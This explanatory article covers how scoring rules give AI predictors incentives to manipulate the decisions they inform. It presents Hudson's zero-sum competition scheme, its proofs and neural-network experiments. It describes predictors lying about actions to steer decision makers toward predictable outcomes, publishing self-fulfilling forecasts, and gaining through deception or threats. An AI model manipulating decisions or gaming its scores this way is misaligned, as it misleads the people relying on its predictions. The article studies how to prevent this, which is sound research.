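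Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, students will spend their time on those. They have reason to treat all questions equally only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

In a decision market, experts have a strict incentive to be accurate about every action only if every action has a positive probability of being taken. The same is true for a single predictor, apart from exceptions that rarely matter in practice. The decision maker can read the predictions first and then choose any probabilities above zero, as long as the predictor expects them to do so.

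This method requires the decision maker to sometimes take an action they know is worse, possibly the worst one available. They can do this less often, but the scores then become larger. If they take B once in a million decisions, an honest predictor that gave B a 25% chance of leading to the good outcome loses about 1.39 million points when that outcome occurs. Chen and colleagues show that the market's possible losses have no upper limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

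A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action. Suppose a market opens with a 50% prediction for every action and closes with 10% or 90% for each. Under the quadratic score, the experts' improvement on any one action can be worth up to 0.48 points before it is divided by that action's probability. With a budget of 10 points, the decision maker must give each action a probability of at least 4.8%. If there are 20 actions, these minimums add up to 96%, so the best action gets at most 8.8%.

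The decision maker also has to go through with the random choice. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers and would sometimes have to hire the slower one. They call this "simply not credible". It is sensible to refuse to gamble on an action that might be catastrophic, but a predictor that expects the refusal can rule out any action by predicting a catastrophe.

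Hudson adds that people may not know their exact probability of taking each action, and the scores depend on these probabilities. Boeken and colleagues considered estimating them, but the estimate would have to be correct on average after the division, and it's unclear whether such an estimate exists. Rare actions also require a lot of data in machine learning, because an action with a probability of one in a thousand produces a scored example only about once in a thousand decisions. Rare erasures similarly give a counterfactual oracle little to learn from.

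### Paying the predictor for results

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random choice by giving the predictor a stake in the result. The predictor recommends an action, the decision maker takes it, and the predictor receives a payment proportional to how much the decision maker values the outcome. A firm could do this by giving a consultant some of its shares. The consultant would then want to recommend the action with the highest expected value, even if its result is hard to predict.

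A fixed number of shares gives the predictor no reason to reveal how well the firm will do. The firm can find out by selling it shares at a rising price. In Othman and Sandholm's example, let a share pay 1 if the good outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and let the price per share at any point be half the number of shares already bought. The predictor buys until the price reaches its estimate of the chance of the good outcome. If it recommends A, that chance is 50%, so it buys one share for a total of 0.25, and the share is worth 0.5 on average. If it recommends B, the chance is 25%, so it buys half a share for 0.0625, worth 0.125 on average. The expected profits are 0.25 and 0.0625, the same as the scores from *G*(*p*) = *p*². The predictor therefore recommends A, and its purchase of exactly one share reveals the 50% chance.

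Oesterheld and Conitzer call such payment schemes decision scoring rules. They prove that, apart from some edge cases, every scheme that makes honesty optimal amounts to giving or selling shares in this way. Chen and colleagues had already shown that a decision maker who maximises expected value can get an honest recommendation from a single expert.

The predictor then has a strict incentive to be honest about the best action and its expected value, but not about anything else that might follow from the action. Suppose the firm values money in proportion to the amount, and the predictor knows that a plan will bring in exactly $10 million. It could instead report a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $10 million and a 25% chance of $20 million. Both reports have the same expected value, so the predictor must receive the same expected payment for either. If the firm paid extra for the accurate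 one, the predictor would sometimes recommend a slightly worse plan because its details were easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues do add a small accuracy bonus, but it works only because they assume a known minimum gap between the values of any two actions.

Paying several experts this way has drawbacks too. The firm can't let any of them profit if the project fails, so a sceptical expert can't bet against it. A scheme that gives every expert strict incentives also pays those whose information turns out to be useless, whereas an expert with nothing new to add expects to earn nothing in an ordinary prediction market.

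The greater difficulty is that someone has to put a value on the outcome, which a symmetric score was meant to avoid. The decision maker could wait and rate only the outcome that occurs. That may be easier than comparing long lists of predicted probabilities, as a symmetric score would require. But the predictor's payment then depends on the rating, and Hudson points out that this fails if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or prevents them from reporting honestly. An action that left the decision maker deceived or intimidated could earn the predictor as much as a good one.

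*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists further options. Craig Boutilier's compensation rules pay a predictor that prefers a particular action enough to make it indifferent to which action is taken, although in his model the action doesn't affect the predicted event. A decision maker can also score the predictor on a substitute outcome, or on an outcome known before the decision. The last option is a zero-sum score for several predictors. Hudson uses it to keep the score symmetric while letting the decision maker take the best action every time.

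## Scoring predictors against one another

In Othman and Sandholm's example, a lone predictor lies about action A and nobody contradicts it. Hudson adds a second predictor and rewards each one for how much more accurate it is than the other. This provably lets the decision maker take the best action every time if all the predictors know the true probabilities, but the guarantee can fail if one of them knows more than another.

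### The zero-sum score

Suppose that *n* predictors each report the probabilities of the outcomes under every available action. The decision maker reads the reports and takes action *a*, whose outcomes have the true probabilities *qₐ*. Write *pᵢₐ* for predictor *i*'s report about that action, and let *S* be an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score. The predictor's expected zero-sum score is

*Zᵢ* = *S*(*pᵢₐ*, *qₐ*) − [sum of *S*(*pⱼₐ*, *qₐ*) over all rivals *j*] / (*n* − 1)

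If three predictors' own scores are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, their zero-sum scores are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. The zero-sum scores always add up to zero. Reports about actions that the decision maker didn't take don't affect these scores.

The formula is older than its use for decisions. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, subtracted the other forecasters' average payment from each forecaster's payment, for uses such as betting among several people. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the idea to forecasters who stake different amounts of money. In both schemes, the forecasters predict an event that their forecasts don't affect.

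Competition encourages honest reports only if predictors maximize their expected margin over rivals, not just their chance of winning. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and a rival reports 70%. A predictor that reports 71% beats the rival whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time, although its expected quadratic score is 0.0002 lower. A predictor that maximized only its chance of winning would therefore exaggerate. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* confirms that forecasters who want to do better than a rival should typically push their reports towards 0% or 100%. The zero-sum score discourages this because it counts the margin, and frequent narrow wins don't make up for the occasional larger losses.

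Once the decision maker has chosen an action, a predictor's report about that action doesn't affect its rivals' own scores. The predictor is then maximising an ordinary proper score minus a number it can't change, so its best report about the action is still the honest one.

A predictor can influence which action the decision maker takes, and some actions are easier to predict than others. Under the logarithmic score in Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest report scores −0.693 if the decision maker takes A and −0.562 if they take B, so a lone predictor prefers B. But an honest rival would get the same scores, so the difference between the two predictors is zero either way and neither gains from a switch to B. Nor can a predictor gain by steering the decision maker towards an action that is harder to predict, because that lowers its rival's score as much as its own.

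This cancellation applies only to influence through the choice of action. If everyone expected Bob to win an election, a predictor could bribe him to withdraw, predict that Alice would win, and beat all its rivals. The scheme therefore needs predictors that can only make predictions.

### Two predictors in the example

Action A has a 50% chance of the good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. The decision maker uses the optimistic rule, judging each action by the most favourable prediction any predictor made for it. The table gives the expected scores for several pairs of reports.

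| First predictor's report (A, B) | Second predictor's report (A, B) | Action taken | First predictor's own score | Second predictor's own score | First predictor's zero-sum score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |
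| 50%, 25% | 20%, 25% | A | −0.693 | −0.916 | 0.223 |

If one predictor understates A while its rival is honest, the decision maker still takes A and the dishonest predictor loses. If it overstates B instead, the decision maker takes B, but the dishonest predictor loses because its report about B is wrong. If both predictors understate A, the decision maker takes B and neither predictor loses. But either one could then gain 0.223 by reporting A honestly, so this pair of lies is not an equilibrium.

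### Proof for two predictors

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. The best action is the one the decision maker would take if they knew the true probabilities. Hudson assumes that the decision maker has a fixed way of breaking ties.

In any equilibrium, both predictors have an expected score of zero. A predictor can always report the true probabilities for every action. Whichever action the decision maker then takes, the predictor's report does at least as well in expectation as its rival's, because no report has a higher expected score than the true probabilities. A predictor with a negative expected score could therefore do better by telling the truth, so neither score can be negative in equilibrium. Since the two scores add up to zero, neither can be positive. Lambert and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that an honest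 forecaster in their betting scheme never expects to lose money.

The next step is to show that no prediction in an equilibrium makes an action look better than the best action really is. If one did, the optimistic rule would lead the decision maker to take some action because of such a prediction. That prediction would be false, since no action is that good. The other predictor could report the truth about this action without changing the decision, because the exaggerated prediction would still be the most favourable one. It would then be right about the action taken while its rival was wrong, so its expected score would be positive. But its expected score in equilibrium is zero, by the first step, so it could gain by changing its report, and the reports are not an equilibrium.

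Both predictors must also report the truth about the best action. Suppose one doesn't. It can't have made the action look better than it is, so it has made it look worse. The other predictor can then report the truth about it. No other prediction looks better, so the decision maker takes the action and the honest predictor again has a positive expected score, which contradicts the first step. So in every equilibrium, both predictors are honest about the best action, no other action looks better, and the decision maker takes it.

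At least one equilibrium exists, in which every predictor is honest about everything. No predictor can outscore an honest rival on average, so the best it can expect against one is zero, which it gets by being honest too. The argument is almost the same with more than two predictors. Even one false report about the action taken pulls the rivals' average score below that of an honest report.

In the published version of the paper, Hudson describes an intensive care unit that can offer extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. Under the quadratic score, an honest prediction has an expected score of 0.82 if the hospital withholds the care and 0.68 if it provides it. A lone predictor therefore does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk of death above 90%. If two predictors both put the risk with extra care at 95%, either one could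 report the true 20% instead. The hospital would then provide the care, and the honest predictor's expected score would be 1.125 higher than the other's.

### Honesty about the other actions

The theorem guarantees that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and every predictor is honest about it. It also guarantees that the decision maker would have made the same choice after reading any one of the reports alone. It shows only that honesty about the other actions doesn't lower a predictor's expected score. A predictor that gives B a 15% chance instead of 25% has the same expected score of zero.

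Large lies about these actions are risky, however, because a rival can exploit them. Suppose a predictor claims that B has almost no chance of the good outcome. Its rival could claim just over 50%, so that the decision maker takes B. Both claims are false, but the rival gains if its own is less wrong. Under the logarithmic score, this threat rules out any claim below about 8%. Under the quadratic score, a claim of 0% is still possible in equilibrium, because it is off by 25 points and the rival's claim would have to be off by slightly more.

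The limits are tighter for an action that is almost as good as the best one. If B's true chance were 48%, a rival predictor would have to exaggerate by only a little over 2 points to get B chosen, so under the quadratic score no predictor could safely claim less than 46% for B. Limits can also be tight when one outcome is extremely valuable to the decision maker, because a rival can then make an action look attractive by adding a tiny probability of that outcome and keeping the rest of its report accurate.

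### Other ways of choosing an action

Under the optimistic rule, if an action's chance has been understated, a predictor can correct this by reporting the true chance. Suppose the decision maker went by the least favourable prediction instead, and both predictors claimed that A had a 20% chance. Reporting the true 50% would not get A chosen unless the predictor also lied about B, by claiming that its chance was below 20%. The published version calls the optimistic rule "independent from suboptimal alternatives", because only the most favourable prediction for each action affects the choice.

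A real decision maker might find the rule hard to follow. If one predictor forecasts a triumph and the other a disaster, the rule requires acting on the optimistic forecast. In equilibrium the predictors never disagree this way about the best action, but their incentives depend on the decision maker being committed to following the rule if they did.

Hudson shows that a decision maker with two predictors can average their predictions. This requires the decision maker's preferences to satisfy the independence axiom: someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Anyone who maximises expected value satisfies this axiom.

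Averaging can fail with three predictors. Suppose A has a 70% chance of the good outcome and B has a 60% chance, but all three predictors report 0% for A and 60% for B. Acting alone, one predictor can raise the average for A to at most 33%, by reporting 100%, and lower the average for B to no less than 40%, by reporting 0%. The decision maker therefore takes B whatever that predictor reports, and the false reports are an equilibrium.

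With only two predictors, one of them could report 70% for A and 0% for B. The averages would be 35% and 30%, the decision maker would take A, and the predictor's quadratic score would be 0.98 higher than its rival's. The false report about B would not lower its score, because the decision maker doesn't take B. With three predictors, two could do the same together, and each would gain 0.49. The averaging rule therefore works for larger numbers of predictors if the definition of equilibrium also rules out reports that a group could gain by changing together.

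The decision maker can also pick one predictor at random and take whichever action looks best in its report. This works for any number of predictors and doesn't require the independence axiom. A predictor that corrects a lie about the best action has some chance of being picked, so it gains in expectation. In equilibrium, the same action looks best in every report, so the random choice doesn't affect the decision. The decision maker must be willing to follow the chosen report even if it is implausible.

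None of these rules gives predictors a positive reason to be honest about every action. Hudson proves that a disagreement-seeking rule does. Under this rule, the decision maker takes an action the predictors disagree about if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If a predictor lies about any action, its rival can report the truth about that action and match the liar's predictions for every other action. The decision maker then takes the disputed action, and the liar loses. In the only equilibrium, the predictors are completely honest, so they agree and the decision maker takes the best action.

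Even small errors make this rule useless. If one predictor gives a terrible plan a 2.0% chance of success and the other gives it 2.1%, the decision maker may have to carry it out. If every prediction is slightly off, the predictors disagree about every action, and the choice of action doesn't depend on what the decision maker wants. By contrast, if every prediction is within 1 percentage point of the truth, the optimistic rule leads to an action whose chance of success is at most 2 points below the best.

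### Randomising among acceptable actions

Sometimes the decision maker needs accurate predictions about several actions. Hudson gives the example of training an AI system to propose plans. A reward model could score each plan by its predicted outcome, but people can carry out only one. If the predictions about the others are unreliable, training may reward the wrong plans.

With a single predictor, Chen and colleagues' method requires the decision maker to take every action some of the time, including catastrophic ones. With competing predictors, the decision maker can randomise only among actions they find acceptable. For example, they could take the action that looks best 95% of the time and otherwise choose among the other actions with at least a 40% predicted chance of success. If three actions have true chances of 70%, 60% and 5%, the decision maker takes the first 95% of the time, the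 second 5% of the time, and the third never. In equilibrium, the predictors are honest about the first two actions. They may misstate the third action's chance, but not by enough to get it taken.

Hudson proves this for the optimistic rule under three conditions:

- If an action starts to look better, the decision maker doesn't stop taking it.
- If an action starts to look worse, the decision maker doesn't stop taking any of the others.
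- If the decision maker would never take an action, either before or after a change in its prediction, that change doesn't affect the probabilities of the others.

The decision maker then gives every action the same probability as they would if they knew the truth.

The expected score must now be zero for each action that might be taken, as well as on average. Suppose a predictor expected to lose on one such action and gain on another. It could cut the loss to zero by copying its rival's report about the first action. Under the optimistic rule, copying can't make that action look better, so by the second condition the other action remains possible. The predictor would keep some chance of its gain and have no losses, which can't happen in equilibrium.

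A lone predictor could rule out any action by predicting that it would lead to catastrophe. If a competing predictor did this to an acceptable action, its rival would gain by reporting the truth, because the decision maker would then sometimes take the action. The decision maker also doesn't need to divide scores by the probabilities of the actions, so they don't need to know those probabilities exactly.

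### Whether other scores would work

A second predictor doesn't help if the designer scores each predictor separately. Both could claim that A has a 20% chance and each score −0.562 when the decision maker takes B. If one of them corrected the claim, the decision maker would take A and that predictor's score would fall to −0.693. The lie would therefore be an equilibrium, and both predictors would score higher than if they were honest.

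Hudson also states that any symmetric score that guarantees the best action and honesty about it must be zero-sum. The statement also requires that, whichever action the decision maker takes, an honest report about it has a strictly higher expected score than any other report. Hudson gives this condition in an online summary of the work, but the theorem in the paper omits it. The published version includes the condition in a definition, although the theorem uses a different term.

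The condition matters because the original guarantee concerns only equilibria. A designer could start with a zero-sum score and add odd payments for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium. The modified score would no longer be zero-sum, but it would still lead to the best action.

Even with the condition, the published theorem allows the designer to add a term to a predictor's score if that term depends only on its rivals' reports. The totals may then differ from zero, but the predictor can't change the added term, so its incentives stay the same. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers would have to build them in deliberately.

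### One predictor to recommend, another to predict

In a discussion of an early version of the work, Caspar Oesterheld asked what competition adds over a simpler arrangement. The decision maker asks one predictor to recommend an action and a second to predict what will happen if they follow the recommendation. After taking the recommended action, the decision maker rewards the first predictor in proportion to the value of the result and scores the second with an ordinary proper scoring rule. This gives the first a reason to recommend the best action and the second a reason to predict its outcome honestly, even if their beliefs differ. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already used a similar division in an example where one expert might know the best action and another knew the probabilities.

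Hudson replied that competition doesn't require anyone to specify what the decision maker values. If developers could write that down correctly, they could train an AI system to pursue it directly and would hardly need a predictor.

Oesterheld answered that the simpler arrangement doesn't require this either, since the decision maker can just rate the outcome that occurs. He thought people would be much better at that than at comparing enormous sets of probabilities, which might look good without being good.

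Hudson still considered it safer for a person to choose after seeing the possible consequences than to let a stated set of values in effect determine the choice. But Oesterheld pointed out that a person can do this under both schemes. A decision maker could read a single predictor's full set of conditional predictions, choose an action, and afterwards reward the predictor according to the value of the outcome.

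Oesterheld also argued that competing predictors still have to account for what people want. If someone is choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud, a predictor has little incentive to predict what eating mud would be like, because it predicts that the person won't choose mud.

After talking with Johannes Treutlein, Oesterheld acknowledged one clear advantage of competition, though he didn't think it very important. The simpler arrangement assumes that the decision maker wants the highest expected value, whereas the optimistic rule works for any consistent ranking of the predicted probabilities. A pension fund, for example, might want the highest average return among plans with less than a 1% chance of ruin. It can't express this preference by putting a value on each outcome separately, because whether a plan is acceptable depends on the probability of ruin. With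 competing predictors, the fund can apply its criterion to their reports, but it would have to use the optimistic or the random rule, because its preferences violate the independence axiom that averaging requires.

The main safety difference is that a predictor rewarded by value can still gain from a rating obtained by deception or threats. In the equilibria of the zero-sum scheme, a predictor's expected reward is zero whatever the outcome, so it has no incentive to deceive or threaten. However, the simpler value-based scheme still works when the predictors disagree about the probabilities, a case the proof for the zero-sum score doesn't cover.

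### Decision markets without a subsidy

Competing predictors resemble traders in one of Hanson's decision markets, but these markets normally have a subsidy. In the markets that Chen and colleagues describe, the operator posts an opening prediction for each action and pays for any improvement on it. In total, the operator pays the difference in score between the closing and opening predictions for the action taken.

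An expert scored against the opening prediction is in effect competing with a predictor that never changes its report. If the opening prediction is more wrong about one action than another, the expert can gain by getting the action with the larger error chosen. The expert in the energy company example lied about wind because the market was wrong about solar. The zero-sum score replaces the opening prediction with a second predictor that knows the true chances, so neither predictor has an advantage on any action.

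With two predictors, the scheme is equivalent to a market in which one sets the prices of securities for each action and outcome, and the other buys or sells at those prices. In equilibrium, the prices for the action taken equal the true probabilities, and the second predictor can't profit from trading. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes how to run decision markets by trading securities. Its design has the same expected payoffs as the corresponding scores, although the actual payoffs may be spread differently.

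Human experts might not join a market without a subsidy, because if they all know the same things, each expects to earn zero. Lambert and colleagues cite a theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey that, under certain assumptions, rational people who start from the same beliefs should not bet against each other. People do bet in practice, for instance because they are overconfident. Kilgour and Gerchak allow the organiser to pay each forecaster a separate subsidy, and a flat subsidy doesn't affect what anyone should report. For AI systems, the developer decides whether they take part.

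### Predictions that aren't conditional

The zero-sum score can also apply to ordinary predictions, such as the newspaper's prediction of a bank run. Hudson considers a version in which one designated predictor makes the only published prediction. Its rivals see this prediction before making their own, which stay hidden until the outcome is known.

Suppose the designated predictor publishes *p*, and people's reactions give the event probability *f*(*p*). A second predictor knows this and reports *f*(*p*), so the first can at best tie on average. Under the quadratic score, the first predictor's expected zero-sum score is −2(*p* − *f*(*p*))², which is zero only if *p* is a fixed point. If a fixed point exists, the first predictor therefore publishes one, and its rival reports the same number. In the earlier example with a fixed point at 80%, a lone predictor does best by publishing 90%. With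 a rival, publishing 90% has an expected score of −0.013 because the rival reports the resulting 82%, while publishing 80% has an expected score of zero.

Competing predictors have the same expected score at every fixed point. In the bank run example, that score is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, whereas a lone predictor's expected scores are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. Competition therefore removes the incentive to seek out predictable outcomes, but the newspaper could still publish 90% and cause a run. Hudson calls this version "very much a second-best solution", since nothing in it favours outcomes that are good for the people asking.

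When there is no fixed point, the designated predictor tries to minimize its error. In the Covid-19 example, it does best by publishing exactly 50%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger distancing, so the wave comes.

The order of the reports matters too. Suppose the predictors report at the same time and a random draw then decides whose prediction to publish. Hudson proves that, for any fixed point other than an even split among the outcomes, there is a continuous pattern of reactions under which reporting that fixed point is not an equilibrium. A predictor whose report is published can gain by having moved the outcome away from its rivals' reports, which they can no longer adjust.

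For two predictors, two outcomes and the quadratic score, the gain is easy to calculate. If the rival reports a fixed point *p*\* and the predictor reports *r* instead, its expected score is

2(*r* − *p*\*)(*f*(*r*) − *r*)

This is positive if publishing *r* moves the outcome further from *p*\* than *r* is. In the bank example, a predictor can gain by departing from any of the three fixed points. Suppose the rival reports 90% and the predictor reports 20%. If the newspaper publishes the predictor's report, the risk falls to about 16% and the rival is badly wrong. If it publishes the rival's report, the predictor is badly wrong, but by slightly less, so on average the predictor gains 0.059. It can also gain 0.029 by reporting 80% against a rival that reports 10%, and 0.004 by reporting 70% against one that reports 60%. In the 80% example, which has only one fixed point, a predictor loses by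 reporting anything other than 80%, so two honest predictors have no reason to change their reports even with a random draw.

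## Training experiments with competing predictors

The equilibrium proof shows that honest predictors have no reason to change their reports, but it does not show that training produces honest predictors. Hudson tested whether it does by training small neural networks in a simulated decision problem.

### The simulated decision

In each episode, eight numbers describe the situation. The decision maker chooses one of eight actions, and one of eight outcomes follows. A neural network with random weights stands in for the real world. Given the eight numbers and an action, it produces the true probabilities of the outcomes. The predictor has to learn these probabilities for every action.

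The decision maker has randomly generated preferences and uses the predictions to calculate each action's expected value. If there are two predictors, it uses the more favourable prediction. It then chooses by softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its expected value. Actions with higher expected values are more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen. According to Hudson's theorem on randomised choices, competing predictors should therefore be honest about all eight actions in equilibrium.

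Softmax probabilities also change smoothly with the predictions, so the training program can calculate how a slightly different report would change the choice. Hudson deliberately ran the gradient through this calculation. Training used the logarithmic score.

With φ(*a*) again the probability of taking action *a*, a lone predictor's expected score is Σₐ φ(*a*) *S*(*pₐ*, *qₐ*), and a small change in its reports changes this by

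Σₐ φ(*a*) d*S*(*pₐ*, *qₐ*) + Σₐ *S*(*pₐ*, *qₐ*) dφ(*a*)

The first sum is the fitting term, which improves the predictions. The second is the moving term, which shifts the choice towards actions with higher scores.

Othman and Sandholm's example shows how the two terms interact. The good outcome has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under B. Suppose the predictor reports the chance for B honestly, and the decision maker takes A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−10*d*)), where *d* is the reported chance for A minus the reported chance for B. The table gives the derivative of the expected score with respect to the report for A.

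| Report for A | Probability of choosing A | Fitting term | Moving term | Full derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 92% | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.59 | −0.51 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 38% | 0.71 | −0.83 | −0.12 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.81 | −0.96 | −0.15 |
| 5% | 12% | 1.13 | −1.01 | 0.12 |

If the report starts above about 26%, training on the full derivative brings it to about 47%, which is nearly honest. If it starts lower, it falls to about 6%, and the decision maker then takes the better action only 13% of the time. An untrained network might start on either side of this threshold.

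Hudson describes the same kind of compounding in the simulation. The worse the prediction for an action, the more the predictor gains when the decision maker avoids that action. Training also works against correcting the prediction if the correction would lead the decision maker to choose the action more often.

### Two ways to build a rival

One way to add competition is to score the model against an exact copy of itself. The copy makes the same predictions, but the training program treats them as constants. Otherwise, the difference between the two scores would be zero for every possible report, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

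If the rival reports *rₐ* for each action, the moving term becomes

Σₐ [*S*(*pₐ*, *qₐ*) − *S*(*rₐ*, *qₐ*)] dφ(*a*)

This is zero when the rival is an exact copy, because *rₐ* = *pₐ*. The fitting term doesn't change, since the model can't affect the copy's predictions. Only the fitting column of the table remains, so training raises the report for A until it reaches 50%. The same cancellation works for unconditional predictions, where the moving term that Oesterheld and colleagues derive changes from *g*(*p*)*f*′(*p*) to (*g*(*p*) − *g*(*r*))*f*′(*p*).

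Training against an exact copy is therefore equivalent, at each step, to putting a stop-gradient on the choice of action. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the current reports, whereas the equilibrium proof lets a predictor replace a large lie with the truth all at once.

Hudson's other version uses dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Running the same network twice with different units switched off gives two slightly different sets of predictions. The program updates the network once for each set, treating the other set as fixed. The project report *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI* points out that this avoids training a second model. Hudson used dropout in the other versions too, so that any difference in the results would come from the competition.

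### Preventing manipulation

The first experiment compared both versions with a lone predictor trained on the full gradient. Hudson measured accuracy both with each action weighted by its probability of being chosen and with all eight actions weighted equally. Hudson also measured how well the decision maker did by their own preferences.

The lone predictor ended up with the highest accuracy on the chosen actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then dropped sharply at about the same time as the decision maker's results stopped improving. The predictor was steering the decision maker towards actions that were easier to predict.

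Both competitive versions improved on all three measures, and the decision maker's results kept rising after the point where they levelled off with the lone predictor. The differences between the lone predictor and each competitive version were statistically significant, although Hudson shows them as learning curves and doesn't state their size in the text. The competing predictors were also slightly more accurate on the chosen actions than on the rest, because the actions the decision maker liked best tended to have more predictable outcomes anyway.

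A developer who compared these models only on what happened would have picked the manipulative one. To notice the problem, the developer would need the true probabilities for actions that the decision maker rarely took. The simulation supplies them, but in most real decisions nobody knows them.

### Removing manipulation that a model has learned

The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson continued its training in three ways: against an exact copy, with two dropout versions, and alone with the gradient through the choice of action removed. Removing this gradient is like training on historical data.

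The exact-copy and removed-gradient versions gave similar results, as the cancellation implies. The dropout version lost its manipulative behaviour faster, and both its accuracy and the decision maker's results levelled off at higher values.

The fitting term may explain why unlearning can be slow. It multiplies the correction for each action by the probability that the decision maker takes that action. A manipulative model has made some actions look bad, so the decision maker rarely takes them and the model gets little correction on them. Removing the moving term stops the model from making those predictions worse, but the old errors still lead the decision maker to avoid those actions.

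Hudson's published paper suggests that small disagreements between the dropout versions help training escape from this situation. Suppose both versions understate A's true chance of 50%, one reporting 22% and the other 18%. Under the logarithmic score, the first outscores the second by 0.075 on average whenever the decision maker takes A. The first version therefore gains if the decision maker takes A more often, and it can bring this about by raising its report towards the truth. The second version would gain if the decision maker took A less often, but it can't bring this about by lowering its report, because the decision maker uses the more favourable one.

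If the decision maker averaged the two reports instead, the second version's downward push would roughly cancel the first one's upward push. Hudson saw no major change in the results with averaging, so this asymmetry is probably not the whole explanation. The December 2024 preprint had suggested that Hudson's dropout version may have led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. To test this, one could train a model with the gradient removed and make the decision maker choose more randomly. If that model performed as well as the dropout version, the wider range of actions would be the more likely reason.

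The dropout version's advantage is uncertain. It did significantly better than the model with the gradient removed, but not significantly better than the one trained against an exact copy. Since those two methods produce nearly the same updates, a real advantage over one should also be an advantage over the other. More runs could show whether the advantage is real.

### How far the results reach

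Hudson repeated the work with several changes to the design and found no major differences:

- The decision maker averaged the predictions instead of using the most favourable one.
- Only actions with above-median expected value had any chance of being chosen.
- The quadratic score replaced the logarithmic score.
- More than two predictors competed.
- The model trained on historical data first.

These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one detail of the simulation. But in all of them, the training program has exact information about how each report affects the choice. The lone predictor learned to manipulate because its gradient included that effect, so the experiment can't show how often manipulation would arise in ordinary training.

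If a developer trains only by gradient steps on recorded outcomes, competition with an exact copy adds nothing, because such training already lacks the moving term. Competition should matter more where a stop-gradient doesn't help, as with a predictor that searches for the highest-scoring report or one trained by trial and error on rewards. Hudson's experiments include neither kind of predictor. Hudson considers the theorems the main result, partly because they are meant for systems that pursue goals more than these small networks do.

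Each simulated choice is also separate from the others, so a predictor can't accept a larger error now to make later questions easier, the way some learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments did.

The competing predictors were also very similar. Hudson presents the dropout version as evidence about predictors that disagree, and *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI* adds that different information had no effect in the simulation. But dropout switches off different units each time, so neither predictor has a lasting advantage on any particular action, as a separately trained system might.

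### Language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or an extension to language models. Boeken and colleagues call competition a notable solution, but their simulations test a different solution, which estimates the prediction error from repeated outcomes. Hudson now leads Principled Agents, a research nonprofit that works on other safety properties, such as whether an AI system accepts correction and shutdown.

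The closest work on language models uses nearly the same score for a different purpose. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. Training favoured the answers that scored above the average of all eight.

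With eight answers, an answer's score minus the group average is seven-eighths of its zero-sum score against the other seven. Turtel and colleagues subtract the average to make learning more stable, and they don't test whether it prevents manipulation. They couldn't have tested this with their data, because the events had already happened and no forecast could change them. On 965 new questions, the mean squared error fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 in the version trained on the quadratic score. The zero-sum form is therefore at least compatible with training a large model to forecast better.

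Whether the same subtraction would discourage steering depends on which outcomes the developer uses to score the answers. In the earlier example, the fixed point is 80%, and publishing 90% raises the probability to 82%. If the developer publishes each answer on a separate occasion and scores it on its own outcome, the exaggerated 90% scores higher, and subtracting an average from both scores doesn't change that.

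Now suppose the developer publishes one of the two answers and scores both on the outcome that follows. If people read the 90% forecast, the honest answer earns 0.704 and the exaggerated one 0.692. If they read the 80% forecast, the honest answer earns 0.680 and the exaggerated one 0.660. The honest answer scores higher in both cases, but this doesn't hold for every pattern of reactions. In the bank-run example, a predictor could gain by moving the outcome away from its rivals' reports. Still, the result means a developer can't get the benefit of competition just by using a training method that subtracts a group average.

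*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores language models against one another without access to the right answers. A model earns a higher score if its answer helps another model, called the expert, predict what a third model will answer. The idea is that true and informative answers are better clues to other answers than false ones. After models with 8 billion parameters were trained to deceive, further training on comparisons between high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the truthfulness they had lost, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

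That method could help where the outcome takes too long to observe, but it doesn't address steering. The models answer questions whose correct answers don't depend on their responses, and the scores aren't zero-sum. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, honesty is an equilibrium in which every participant scores at least as high as in any other equilibrium, whereas under Hudson's score every participant scores zero in all equilibria.

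In two other recent studies, a language model's output does affect what happens next. *Machine Spirits* (2026) puts six language-model agents in a simulated asset market for 50 rounds, where a formula sets the price from their predictions. The agents respond to prompts and aren't trained on a zero-sum score. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies language models whose updates change the data they will later learn from, but it doesn't make predictors compete.

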